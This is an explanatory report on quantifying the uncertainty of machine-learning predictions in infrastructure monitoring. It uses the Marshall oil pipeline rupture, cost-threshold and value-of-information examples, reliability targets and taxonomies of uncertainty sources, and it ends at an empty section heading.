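# Uncertainty quantification for machine-learning predictions in the monitoring of physical infrastructure

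## What monitoring models predict and why they must state their confidence

Structural health monitoring means judging the condition of a structure from sensors left on it or from repeated remote measurements. It is used on bridges, dams, pipelines, quay walls and power equipment, which age slowly, are expensive to replace and rarely fail. Most owners still follow fixed rules. Kamariotis, Chatzi and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring-Supported Value Generation for Managing Structures and Infrastructure Systems*, note that codes typically require bridge inspections every two or three years, whatever the bridge's condition. Sensors collect data between inspections, and machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to examples, turns those data into predictions such as the depth of a crack, the pressure a pipe can bear or the years a part has left. Uncertainty quantification means estimating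 how far off such a prediction may be and expressing that as a probability that an owner can act on and an outsider can check.

There is plenty of research on this subject, but Laflamme, Blasch and colleagues (2026) report in *Roadmap*, a survey by several dozen specialists, that very few artificial-intelligence methods have reached working monitoring systems. For civil structures, they say the most important obstacle is probably the shortage of labelled data, meaning readings for which the true state of the structure is also known. This shortage also makes it hard to know how wrong a prediction is likely to be.

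### From a sensor reading to a repair

Worden, Dervilis and Farrar, in *Applying the Concept of Complexity to Structural Health Monitoring*, divide the work into four steps: operational evaluation (deciding which damage matters and how the structure operates), data acquisition, feature extraction, and classification of those features with a statistical model. In-line inspection of an oil pipeline for cracks, in which an instrument travels inside the pipe and measures its wall, involves all four. *The Past, Present and Future of Structural Health Monitoring* (2025) notes that many specialists reserve the word "monitoring" for permanently installed sensors on a structure that stays in service. In-line inspection falls outside that definition because the instrument leaves with the oil, but the steps from reading to prediction are the same.

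The instrument sends a pulse of sound into the steel at an angle, and a crack reflects part of it. The instrument records the strength of the echo over time, which does not directly give the crack's depth. Specialists treat it as an axiom that sensors cannot measure damage, and UC San Diego lists this with other axioms from a 2007 paper by Worden, Farrar, Manson and Park. Somebody has to choose features of the signal, here the height of the echo and the length of pipe over which it persists. A learned model then estimates the depth from those features. It was trained on cracks whose depth people measured directly, by digging up the pipe or cutting test pieces. A strength formula combines the depth with the crack's length and the wall's thickness to give the pressure at which the pipe would burst. An engineer compares that pressure with a limit, and either sends an excavation crew or leaves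 the pipe in the ground until the next inspection.

Errors in each conversion carry over to the next. Another axiom on the same list is that, without careful feature extraction, a measurement that responds strongly to damage also responds strongly to changes in operating and environmental conditions. On a bridge, the usual feature is a natural frequency of vibration, which falls when the structure cracks but also changes when the deck warms.

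A monitoring model predicts whether there is damage, how severe it is, or how long the part will last. Engineers who work on machinery often add identifying the cause of the damage as a separate task. Owners use damage detection to decide whether to send someone to look. Severity estimates support what Kamariotis and colleagues call condition-based maintenance, where current damage crossing a threshold triggers the work. Estimates of remaining life support predictive maintenance, where a forecast triggers it.

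The questions also get harder in that order, because they need examples that are harder to get. A model can learn what normal looks like from a healthy structure alone. To grade severity, it needs examples of known damage. To forecast remaining life from data alone, it needs records that run all the way to failure. Kamariotis and colleagues point out that such records typically do not exist for safety-critical infrastructure, where each structure tends to have its own design. Nobody runs dams to failure to collect data, as a factory can with identical bearings. Forecasts of remaining life, which owners would most like to rely on, therefore have the least evidence behind them.

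### Stating a prediction as probabilities

Suppose a model's best single estimate of a crack's depth is 2.0 mm. A *predictive distribution* replaces that estimate with probabilities across all possible depths: 5 percent that the crack is shallower than 1.4 mm, 45 percent that it is between 1.4 and 2.0 mm, 45 percent that it is between 2.0 and 2.6 mm, and 5 percent that it is deeper than 2.6 mm. A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. Here, the distribution gives a 90 percent prediction interval of 1.4 to 2.6 mm.

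A model's stated confidence may be wrong. *Coverage* is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. If crews dig up 100 cracks and find 82 depths inside their 90 percent intervals, coverage is 82 percent and the intervals are too narrow. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, meaning that events with a declared probability p occur with relative frequency p (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*). If 200 cracks each got a 5 percent chance of being deeper than some limit, about ten should turn out deeper. Engineers also use "calibration" for fitting the constants of a physical model to measurements, which this report calls model updating. *Sharpness* is how narrow the stated intervals are, so an interval of plus or minus 0.6 mm is sharper than one of plus or minus 1.5 mm.

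Some of the literature uses "calibration" to mean coverage, but the difference matters for safety. Suppose a model's 90 percent intervals contain exactly 90 percent of the true crack depths, but every miss is a crack deeper than the upper end. Coverage is perfect, but the model is miscalibrated because it predicted a 5 percent chance of a crack beyond the upper end and the real frequency is 10 percent. Misses on that side are the only ones that can burst the pipe.

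Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows this with a simulation. On each of 10,000 occasions, a computer draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster knows μ and gives exactly that second distribution. Another ignores μ and always gives the overall distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both pass the standard calibration check, but the first forecaster's 90 percent intervals are about 3.3 units wide and the second's about 4.7. In pipeline work, the second forecaster would be like a model that gives every crack in the line the same spread of depths. Its probabilities would be right over the whole line but would not help an operator choose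 where to dig.

Gneiting and colleagues propose making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can sharpen an interval by shrinking it. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on what then happens. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also pairs the two properties, noting that a calibrated forecast can be uninformative if it lacks sharpness and that a sharp forecast is not trustworthy unless it is calibrated.

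A single-number prediction is an interval of zero width. It is as sharp as a prediction can be, but it almost never equals the true value exactly.

### The Marshall rupture

On July 25, 2010, a 30-inch oil pipeline broke in a wetland in Marshall, Michigan, during a scheduled shutdown by its operator, Enbridge. Control-room staff blamed the leak alarms on vapor bubbles in the oil, restarted the pumps twice, and learned of the break more than 17 hours later from a gas utility worker. About 843,000 gallons escaped, and about 320 people reported symptoms of exposure. By 2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million. These figures come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

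The pipe broke under an ordinary load because corrosion and cracking had weakened it. Its maximum operating pressure was 624 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), and Enbridge had temporarily lowered the limit at the nearby pumping station to 523 psig because of other corrosion defects, which played no part in the break. The highest pressure recorded at that station just before the rupture was 486 psig. The pipe's tape coating had come loose, the steel beneath it had corroded, and cracks had started in the corroded patches and joined together. At the deepest point, the cracks extended 0.213 inch into a wall 0.254 inch thick.

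Enbridge had known about the feature for five years. An ultrasonic crack inspection in 2005 found six crack-like features on that length of pipe. One of them, 51.6 inches long, lay where the pipe later broke, and its reported depth was between 12 and 25 percent of the wall thickness. Enbridge excavated a crack-like feature if its depth exceeded 40 percent of the wall thickness or if its calculated failure pressure was below 796 psig, the pressure of the pipe's original water test. The 51.6-inch feature had a calculated failure pressure between 796 and 867 psig, so it met neither criterion and Enbridge did not excavate it.

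In that calculation, Enbridge's engineers treated the reported crack depths as exact, although the tool had a stated tolerance of ±0.02 inch (about half a millimetre). They started from the top of the reported depth band, which gave some margin. But when the first result came out too low, their practice was to ask the inspection contractor for a refined depth and calculate again, and the contractor did not vouch for the accuracy of refined depths. Rechecking only the unfavourable results tends to bias the errors in one direction. The deepest of the six features escaped excavation this way.

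Enbridge used the crack tool's wall thickness of 0.285 inch for the whole segment, although the nominal thickness was 0.25 inch. The contractor later explained that the tool measured the wall to help size cracks and that the figure was never meant as an accurate local value. Nobody compared it with the proper wall measurements from a 2004 inspection. Using the thicker value raised the pipe's calculated pressure rating by 14 percent.

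The tool also underestimated the depth of cracks in corroded pipe wall. It measured depth from the surface next to the crack, so it left out any metal that corrosion had already removed there. The 2004 inspection had mapped corrosion up to 0.087 inch deep where the crack later went deepest, but Enbridge had no procedure for combining the two surveys.

To set the date of the next inspection, Enbridge's engineers modeled how cracks grow slowly by ordinary fatigue, under repeated pressure cycles. Corrosion fatigue, in which a corrosive environment speeds this growth, can be ten or more times faster. The fatigue model gave a reinspection interval longer than the five years allowed by law, so the legal limit determined the date. When the pipe broke, the next crack inspection was already under way. The inspection tool had entered the line the day before and was upstream of the break.

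The table shows roughly how the omissions add up. It starts from the top of the reported depth band, 0.071 inch (25 percent of 0.285 inch), and applies the corrections one after another by simple subtraction. For corrosion it uses the 0.030 inch that the NTSB's laboratory measured at the deepest point of the crack after the accident, which is lower than the 2004 maximum.

| Correction | Sound wall left under the crack (inch) |
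|---|---|
| None: Enbridge's inputs | 0.214 |
| Nominal wall, 0.25 inch | 0.179 |
| Tool tolerance, 0.02 inch | 0.159 |
| Corrosion, 0.030 inch | 0.129 |

That is 40 percent less steel, but burst pressure does not fall in proportion to the remaining wall, because crack length also matters. The NTSB therefore redid the calculation with Enbridge's software and 2005 assumptions, varying the tolerance, wall thickness and treatment of corrosion. Any one of these changes brought the failure pressure below 796 psig and would have put the feature on the excavation list.

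A stated uncertainty might not have saved the pipe, and a larger safety margin would have done so without one. Enbridge excavated corrosion defects when their calculated failure pressure fell below 1.39 times the maximum operating pressure, or 867 psig. The same margin for cracks would have led it to excavate the 51.6-inch feature, but Enbridge used a smaller margin for cracks, even though it considered crack tools less accurate than corrosion tools. The contractor had also misclassified the feature as a single crack. A junior analyst had labelled it a cluster of small cracks, but a supervisor changed the label. Under the rule for clusters, Enbridge would probably have excavated it. An interval around the depth would not have corrected the label, though a probability attached to the label might have prompted a second look.

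The contractor did state the uncertainty, as a tolerance, but it went no further than the specification. After another of its lines broke in Saskatchewan in 2007, Enbridge began to include tool tolerances in its assessments of that line, but it never went back to the 2005 data for Line 6B, which failed at Marshall. A stated uncertainty is useful only if it is carried through every later step of the calculation and into the decision rule. Here the rule compared one number with another, so a feature no more than 9 percent above the threshold got the same treatment as one far above it. Had the engineers written the result as, say, 830 psig with a standard deviation of 60 (invented figures, but inside the range the NTSB reports), they would have seen a better than one-in-four chance that the pipe was already below its own limit.

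### One number from a learned model

Enbridge's engineers used a conventional calculation rather than machine learning, with a formula and named inputs that investigators could later change one at a time. The case is relevant because a learned model that gives one number omits the same things by default.

Such a model usually learns by reducing its average squared error on the training examples. It then predicts one value for each input, roughly the average depth of the past cracks that gave similar echoes, and discards how widely those depths varied. If the input table lists the wall as 0.285 inch, the model uses that value even if the actual thickness differs. If the training cracks came mostly from clean pipe, the predicted depths will be too shallow in corroded pipe, and if the training histories contain only ordinary fatigue, the model will forecast all crack growth as fatigue. A single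 number cannot convey measurement error, variation in an input, or a missing mechanism, which are different kinds of omission.

A learned model has an advantage over Enbridge's formula because it could learn the average under-reading from enough excavated cracks in corroded pipe. But only excavation gives the true depths, and operators excavate the features that their rules select. The 51.6-inch crack was just on the safe side of the threshold and was not excavated, so a crack like it would have been missing from the training data.

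Single-number prediction is still the norm in research. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviewed 212 studies that combine physical knowledge with machine learning to detect faults, assess condition or forecast remaining life. The vast majority give only deterministic predictions, with no calibrated confidence to inform a decision. None of the 212 connected its gains in accuracy to better maintenance decisions or money saved. About half of the work concerns lithium-ion batteries and bearings, for which public data are relatively plentiful, so the review is indirect evidence about bridges and pipelines. Still, reporting of confidence seems unlikely to be better where failure data are scarcer.

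Adding physics does not solve the problem, and Braun and colleagues think it could make it worse in one respect. Physical constraints can narrow a model's predictive distribution by ruling out impossible values, which helps as long as the physics holds. If the physics stops holding, for instance because one damage mechanism replaces another, the same constraints can leave the stated uncertainty dangerously miscalibrated. A fatigue-only growth law applied to a corroding pipe would be an example.

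## Working out how much confidence a decision needs

An operator deciding whether to dig up a corroded pipe needs to know whether the chance of a burst is high enough to justify the cost of digging, not the exact burst pressure. The operator can calculate this threshold probability from the costs alone, before anyone chooses a model, and it determines how good the model's stated uncertainty has to be.

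### When acting is cheaper than waiting

Say that acting, whether by digging, repairing or closing a bridge, costs C_A, and that a failure costs C_F. Let p be the probability of failure if the owner does nothing over the period that the decision covers, such as the years until the next inspection. Doing nothing then costs p × C_F on average. Acting costs C_A plus p′ × C_F, where p′ is the failure probability that remains after the repair. Acting is cheaper when

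(p − p′) × C_F > C_A.

A good repair makes p′ negligible, so the condition becomes p > C_A / C_F, where C_A / C_F is the expected-cost threshold. Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026), in *The Last Expectation*, start from the same calculation and state its main assumption, which is that every consequence has a price and the owner minds a loss of $50 million exactly fifty times as much as a loss of $1 million.

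This running example uses invented numbers. A corroded oil pipe runs at 600 psi. A learned model predicts that it would fail at 750 psi, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 40 psi. The pipe bursts if its true failure pressure is below 600 psi, which is 3.75 standard deviations below the prediction. The probability of that is about 0.009 percent, or 1 in 11,000. Excavation costs $150,000 and a rupture costs $50 million, so digging is worthwhile only if the probability of a rupture is above 0.3 percent. Leaving the pipe alone costs about $4,400 on average, far less than excavation, so the operator does not dig.

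The excavation price is realistic. *Supplemental Comments* (2025), filed by the US gas-industry associations INGAA, AGA and GPA Midstream, projects more than 22,000 crack excavations over seven years at a cost of over $4 billion, or about $180,000 each.

The 40 psi figure is less certain, and nothing so far shows that it is right. The table varies only the standard deviation.

| Standard deviation (psi) | Failure probability | Average cost of leaving the pipe | Cheaper choice |
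|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.009% | $4,400 | Leave |
| 50 | 0.13% | $67,000 | Leave |
| 55 | 0.32% | $160,000 | Dig |
| 60 | 0.62% | $310,000 | Dig |

The choice changes at a standard deviation just below 55 psi. Confirming a probability of 0.009 percent directly would take tens of thousands of comparable pipes, but the operator only has to establish that the true standard deviation is under 55 psi, which is much easier. The margin is smaller when a rupture would cost more. If a rupture cost $767 million, as the cleanup at Marshall had by 2012, the threshold probability would fall to 0.02 percent and a standard deviation of just over 42 psi would justify the dig.

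The failure probability also depends on the shape of the error distribution. Suppose the errors follow a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped like the normal but produces more extreme values. With the same standard deviation of 40 psi, the 90 percent prediction interval narrows only slightly, from ±66 psi to ±62 psi, but the failure probability rises from 0.009 percent to 0.24 percent, nearly at the threshold. A model can therefore have accurate 90 percent intervals and still be badly wrong about the failure probability on which the decision depends.

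Dividing one cost by the other works for a single choice. When readings keep arriving, waiting also has value, because the next reading may settle the question. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (Li, Beck and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by simulating many possible futures and choosing the warning threshold with the lowest average cost. The cost of a late warning includes a new bridge, lost lives, detours and lost time, while the cost of an unnecessary one includes only detours and lost time. The paper tests the method on strain records from a Swedish lifting bridge on which a truss member had partly cracked. For the two gauges near the crack, the best threshold was a failure probability of about 0.06 percent, and it fell as failure became more expensive relative to closure. With forecasts of only a few days to a month ahead, the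 risk stayed below the threshold and the method gave no warning, although the crack was real. The test also used later readings that a bridge manager would not yet have had, so it demonstrates the calculation more than how the method would perform in service.

### Safety targets and the price of a life

An owner who skips a dig saves money, but people living along the pipe bear much of the risk. This is one reason regulators do not leave safety to the owner's cost calculations. In *Target Reliability*, part of a model code for engineers, the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) accepts cost optimisation where economic losses dominate but calls it controversial where lives are at stake. Structural codes therefore set a maximum failure probability, usually expressed as a *reliability index*, β. The failure probability is p = Φ(−β), the probability that a normal variable falls more than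 β standard deviations below its mean. The pipe in the example has an index of 3.75.

JCSS gives these targets for one year, with the failure probability in brackets:

| Relative cost of making the structure safer | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (10⁻³) | 3.3 (5 × 10⁻⁴) | 3.7 (10⁻⁴) |
| Normal | 3.7 (10⁻⁴) | 4.2 (10⁻⁵) | 4.4 (5 × 10⁻⁶) |
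| Small | 4.2 (10⁻⁵) | 4.4 (5 × 10⁻⁶) | 4.7 (10⁻⁶) |

The targets follow the same pattern as the expected-cost threshold, tightening as failure gets worse and loosening as safety gets more expensive. This is because JCSS derived them from cost-benefit analysis on behalf of the public, using simple representative structures. A code target is therefore the result of a cost calculation made in advance for society rather than for the owner. JCSS considers 4.2 the target for the most common design situation, and adds that targets for existing structures should usually be lower because strengthening them costs more. If the example pipe's 0.009 percent failure probability covers one year, the pipe misses 4.2 but meets 3.3, the target for moderate consequences and expensive safety measures. JCSS had buildings and bridges in mind, so this comparison only gives a sense of scale.

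The Eurocodes, Europe's common design standards, have a central target reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years, or a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. Formichi (2025) confirms this target for the second generation in *EN 1990 Eurocode*. If the years are independent, it corresponds to an annual index of about 4.7, which is stricter than JCSS's usual 4.2. Under the code, national authorities can choose another value but should consider public aversion to failure, the consequences and the expense.

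Designers rarely calculate β. They multiply the loads by fixed factors, typically 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones, and trust that these meet the target. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) calculates β for 810 such design cases. The average was between 3.48 and 3.74, depending on which of three permitted formulas a country adopts. Under the formula with the highest average, individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, or from about 1 failure in 120 to 1 in 300,000. Separate factors for wind, snow and imposed loads would have halved the spread but raised the snow factor from 1.5 to 2.35. Formichi reports the arguments against such a jump: its theoretical basis is debatable, there is no bad safety record to correct, and the economic effects could be far-reaching. Köhler and his co-authors also found no reports of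 more failures under the formulas with lower averages, and they caution that the absolute values depend on their assumptions. A calculated β is therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting how many will collapse.

US pipeline rules use a ratio instead. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety Repair Criteria for Hazardous Liquid and Gas Transmission Pipelines* (2026), a rule the federal pipeline regulator proposed in July, divides the predicted failure pressure by the maximum operating pressure. On the higher-risk oil lines it covers, a ratio of 1.1 or less would require an immediate response, and 1.39 or less a response within a year. If the example pipe's maximum is 600 psi, its ratio is 1.25, so the operator would have to respond within a year even though the cost calculation favours leaving it alone. The ratio doesn't account for how accurate the prediction is. For the same pipe at a ratio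 of 1.39, a standard deviation of 40 psi in the prediction implies a failure probability of a few in a billion, while 100 psi implies about 1 percent. PHMSA would also require operators to include uncertainties such as tool tolerance in their evaluations, which would partly account for this difference.

Owners who want to include lives in the cost calculation need a monetary value for them. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) values a *statistical life* at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. This means that if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Li and colleagues used €1.67 million per person in their bridge study. If a rupture of the example pipe would kill five people on average, DOT's value lowers the threshold from 0.3 to 0.12 percent. The bridge study's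 value, treating a euro as a dollar, lowers it only to 0.26 percent.

People usually defend pricing lives on the grounds that any rule short of unlimited spending implies a price, and that stating it lets people compare safety measures. JCSS describes this approach, in which code writers choose a target whose cost per life saved is comparable to that of similar systems. The objections are harder to put into a formula. An average counts one accident with a hundred deaths the same as a hundred accidents with one death each, but the public does not. It also leaves out whether the people at risk agreed to it. Even official prices can change. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that in February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its 2024 guidance valuing a child's life at twice an adult's. The practical approach for a pipeline operator is to treat the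 regulator's limit as a minimum and use the expected-cost threshold to decide which further safety measures are worth taking.

### Repair budgets, reserves and insurance

A threshold identifies every repair that pays for itself, but the budget may not cover them all. If it doesn't, the owner should rank the repairs by expected loss avoided per dollar spent. In this invented case, all three defects are above their thresholds and the budget is $250,000.

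| Defect | Failure probability | Cost of failure | Cost of dig | Expected loss avoided | Avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | $20 million | $100,000 | $200,000 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.5% | $50 million | $150,000 | $250,000 | 1.7 |
| C | 0.2% | $200 million | $150,000 | $400,000 | 2.7 |

An owner who starts with the most likely failures digs up A and B and avoids $450,000 of expected loss. For the same money, an owner who ranks by expected loss avoided per dollar digs up C and A and avoids $600,000.

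Ranking tolerates some errors that comparing each probability with a threshold does not. If a model understates every probability by the same factor, the order does not change. But a standard deviation that is too small understates some probabilities more than others. Raising it from 40 to 55 psi multiplies the example pipe's failure probability by 36, while the probability for a weaker pipe, with a predicted failure pressure of 680 psi, rises from 2.3 to 7.3 percent, a factor of about three. Overconfidence therefore understates risk by the largest factor in the pipes that look safest, and the ranking can go wrong when those pipes would also do the most damage.

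Reserves and insurance depend on the total loss across many assets. Suppose an operator has left 200 defects in the ground, each with a 0.05 percent chance per year of a $50 million rupture. The expected loss is $5 million a year, but about nine years in ten would pass without a rupture. If the defects fail independently, a reserve of $50 million is enough in more than 99 years out of 100. An insurer that pays everything above the first $10 million of each rupture would need $4 million a year to break even, before expenses and profit.

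These calculations are fragile because the same error often affects the estimates for many defects. If one inspection tool undersized all 200 defects and the true probability of rupture is 0.5 percent each, the expected loss is $50 million a year. The operator would have two or more ruptures, enough to exhaust the reserve, in about one year in four. The insurer's break-even premium would rise to $40 million. Before quoting terms, an insurer would want to know how the operator tested those probabilities and whether their errors could be correlated.

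### Whether a sensor is worth buying

A sensor saves money only if its readings can change what the owner does. The *value of information* is the expected cost of the best decision without the readings, minus the expected cost when the owner sees the readings first and then chooses:

value of information = min over actions of E[cost] − E over readings [min over actions of E[cost given the reading]].

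Here E means the average over everything uncertain. Friedli and colleagues then subtract the cost of measuring, and the best system has the largest remainder.

Suppose a section of pipe is either damaged or sound (the numbers here are again invented). A damaged section has a 10 percent chance of rupturing before the next inspection, so leaving it costs $5 million on average. A sound section never ruptures. Digging costs $150,000 and removes the risk. If there is a 1 percent chance the section is damaged, leaving it costs $50,000 on average, so the owner does not dig.

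The owner can buy a sensor that gives an alarm for 90 percent of damaged sections and 5 percent of sound ones. The chance of an alarm is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.85 percent. After an alarm, the chance of damage is 0.009 / 0.0585, about 15 percent, and digging is cheaper than leaving the pipe. With no alarm, the chance is about 0.1 percent, and the owner leaves the pipe. On average, the digs cost 0.0585 × $150,000, or $8,775, and missed damage costs 0.001 × $5 million, or $5,000. The total of $13,775 is $36,225 less than the $50,000 expected without the sensor, so the sensor is worth up to $36,225 to the owner. A perfect sensor would be worth $48,500.

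The same sensor has a very different value on other sections.

| Chance of damage before any reading | Best choice without the sensor | Value of the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Leave | $0 |
| 1% | Leave | $36,000 |
| 3% | Either | $124,000 |
| 20% | Dig | $17,000 |
| 30% | Dig | $0 |

Digging up a pipe is not justified at a prior probability of 0.1 percent, even after an alarm, but is justified at 30 percent even without one. Information is most useful when digging and leaving the pipe are almost equally good choices.

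If false alarms rise to 40 percent of sound sections and the chance of damage is 1 percent, the owner should ignore the alarms, so the sensor is worth nothing. An owner who digs at every alarm anyway spends $65,750 on average, $15,750 more than with no sensor. Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi (2019), in *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments*, prove more generally that information cannot have negative value if the owner follows the best long-run policy, but that this guarantee fails for the simpler rules owners usually follow.

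*A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring* (Kamariotis, Chatzi and Straub, 2022) compares the average lifetime costs of a bridge with and without vibration sensors, using 1,000 simulated 50-year histories for each arrangement. The bridge is a computer model with two spans, in which floods and gradual scour (the washing away of soil around a foundation) weaken the middle pier. Failure costs €50 million, a repair €600,000 and an inspection €20,000. Without sensors, inspectors visit every five years, after floods, and whenever the estimated failure rate gets too high. With 12 sensors, the five-yearly visits stop.

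| Situation | Value of monitoring |
|---|---|
| Gradual scour and observed floods | €111,000 |
| Sudden damage that nobody notices at the time | €142,000 |
| Sensors avoid some week-long closures after floods, at €150,000 a day | €1.34 million |
| As in the first row, but authorities impose a stricter repair threshold | €77,000 |

Most of the savings come from avoided closures, so they go only to an owner who would keep the bridge open based on sensor data. In the last row, authorities require a repair at an annual failure rate of 10⁻⁵, while the cost-optimal threshold is 10⁻³ (0.1 percent). That optimum is one-twelfth of the ratio of repair cost to failure cost, probably because a repair restores the pier and so also prevents failures in many later years. An owner who compares costs over only one year would repair too late.

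The study calls its figures an upper limit. They leave out the price of the sensors and assume that the system never breaks down and that the owner trusts it completely. The study also uses the same bridge model to simulate the readings and to interpret them, so it does not test what happens when the model is wrong. Some simplifications, such as considering only one deteriorating component, lower the figures instead.

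Owners typically set thresholds by engineering judgement and rarely optimise them, according to a 2024 position paper by Kamariotis and colleagues. Where a code prescribes the inspections, sensors cannot reduce their cost, which removes a source of savings in the bridge study. Rules are looser for serviceability, meaning whether a structure works as intended, so monitoring may be easier to introduce there. Owners also lose trust in a system after too many false alarms. They are often unsure what a failure or closure would cost them, so estimates of a sensor's value vary widely. The position paper recommends that owners first work out the expected cost of current practice, then add monitoring in stages while keeping the familiar inspections. This seems sensible because it gives the owner a comparison they can check.

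### What wrong confidence costs

Suppose an operator has 100 pipes like the one in the running example. If the model gives a standard deviation of 40 psi and the correct value is 60 psi, the operator leaves them all in the ground. The expected rupture losses are $31 million, and digging up all the pipes would cost $15 million, so overconfidence costs $16 million. If the model gives 60 psi and the correct value is 40 psi, the operator spends $15 million digging up all 100 pipes to avoid less than half a million dollars of expected losses, so underconfidence costs about $14.6 million.

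The two errors cost about the same on average, but only unnecessary digs appear as a bill every year. If the model is overconfident, there is a 54 percent chance that none of the 100 pipes ruptures, in which case the operator may well conclude that the model was right.

Most complaints that reach regulators are about the visible error, unnecessary repairs. PHMSA says its older criteria, based on generic depths, forced operators to repair pipe in good condition, and it expects the proposed rule to save about $390 million a year. Three trade groups, INGAA, AGA and GPA Midstream, estimate that their own proposals would eliminate 61 percent of crack excavations. They represent the companies that pay for the digs, they surveyed only 12 operators, and they count a dig as unnecessary if their proposed criteria would not require it. The figure may still be roughly right, but a history of few ruptures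 is weak evidence for it, as the example of the 100 pipes illustrates.

Overconfidence is also harder for an operator to discover than underconfidence. Digging too often produces the measurements needed to correct the standard deviation, but an operator that digs too rarely collects few of them and can stay overconfident until a pipe breaks.

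## Listing the sources of uncertainty and adding them up

The example pipe stayed in the ground because its predicted failure pressure had a standard deviation of 40 psi, and a standard deviation above about 55 psi would have justified digging. Suppose the operator got the 40 psi by converting the inspection tool's stated tolerance into pressure. The tolerance is easy to get because the inspection contractor supplies it, but it covers only one source of error in the prediction. The wall may also be thinner than the records show, the model may misjudge corroded steel, and the training data may contain no pipe like this one.

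### Kennedy and O'Hagan's six sources

*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) lists six sources of uncertainty, and later authors usually build on that list. "Calibration" in the title means model updating. Kennedy and O'Hagan wrote about computer programs that simulate physical processes, and they tried their method on data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia. The six sources apply just as well to a program that predicts when a pipe will burst.

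*Parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about the right value of a constant in the model, such as the toughness of a batch of steel. Engineers often fit the constant to measurements and then treat the fitted value as exact. Kennedy and O'Hagan object to this "plug-in" prediction because the fitted value is only an estimate, and the prediction should include the remaining uncertainty. *Parametric variability* is the spread that arises when nobody specifies or controls an input, so that it has no single value. For example, wall thickness varies along a pipe, so a model that uses one thickness for a whole segment will be wrong by a different amount at each point.

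*Model discrepancy*, which they call model inadequacy, is the error that remains when all the parameters are right. They define it as the difference between the true average of the real process and the program's output at the true input values. They also point out that if the model is imperfect, the true parameter values do not necessarily give perfect predictions, so it is unclear what makes them true. A gauge can establish the true wall thickness, but many models contain constants that nobody can measure separately.

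*Residual variability* is variation in the real process when every input the model specifies stays the same. Two pipes with identical recorded dimensions and defects can burst at different pressures, either because fracture is partly random or because the pipes differ in something the model leaves out. *Measurement error* (also called "observation error") is the noise and bias in what an instrument reports.

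The sixth source, *code uncertainty*, is uncertainty about what a computer program would output for inputs on which nobody has run it. If one simulation of a cracked pipe takes hours, an engineer might run it for fifty combinations of depth, length and thickness and estimate the rest with a *surrogate*, a fast statistical approximation of the program. The surrogate's error at the untried inputs is *interpolation error*. It involves no randomness, since running the program would give the answer, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* (2021) notes that it becomes zero when the analyst uses the original program. O'Hagan's lecture slides, *Uncertainty in Computer Models*, illustrate it with a surrogate built from two runs. The surrogate reproduces both results exactly, and its uncertainty is greatest between them. Adding a third run shifts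 the estimate and reduces the uncertainty.

### Five classes for a monitored structure

In *On the Consistent Classification and Treatment of Uncertainties in Structural Health Monitoring* (2025), Kamariotis, Vlachas and colleagues regroup these sources for structures that carry changing loads, age slowly and have sensors attached. The table shows how the two schemes correspond.

| Kennedy and O'Hagan | Kamariotis and colleagues | Example |
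|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty | Model parameter/variable uncertainty | Toughness of the steel |
| Parametric variability | Not matched; closest to inherent variability | Wall thickness along the pipe |
| Model discrepancy | Model form uncertainty | A fatigue law applied to a corroding pipe |
| Residual variability | Both model form uncertainty and inherent variability | Identical pipes bursting at different pressures |
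| Measurement error | Measurement uncertainty | Crack depth reported by the tool |
| Code uncertainty | Model form uncertainty | A simulation nobody has run |
| No separate class | Input uncertainty | Wind on a bridge deck |

The 2025 scheme gives loads their own class because sensors can rarely measure them. This matters more for a bridge exposed to wind than for a pipe with a pressure gauge. Residual variability appears twice because its two causes, real randomness and an unrecorded condition, call for different treatment. The scheme's own comparison table does not include parametric variability. Kamariotis and colleagues describe it as inputs that change with time, for instance as a structure deteriorates, but inputs can also differ from place to place, as wall thickness does. They allow deterioration to be represented in several classes, so two analysts could classify the same thinning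 wall differently.

The schemes also define code uncertainty differently. Kamariotis and colleagues attribute it to turning a mathematical model into a computer program, and put it in the same class as solver errors. Kennedy and O'Hagan use the term for uncertainty about a program's output at inputs for which it has not yet been run. More runs reduce this second kind of uncertainty but do not fix programming mistakes, so an engineer deciding how to allocate simulation runs should keep the two apart.

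When adding up errors, counting each one exactly once matters more than which class it goes into. The Marshall omissions fit either scheme reasonably well. The tool tolerance and the depth hidden by corrosion were measurement error, the single wall thickness was parametric variability, and the fatigue-only growth law was model discrepancy. It is also easy to count an error twice. If a developer tests a model on excavated pipes using the tool's readings as inputs, the spread of the test errors already includes the tool's error, so adding the tolerance separately would overstate the total.

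### What the sources mean for a learned model

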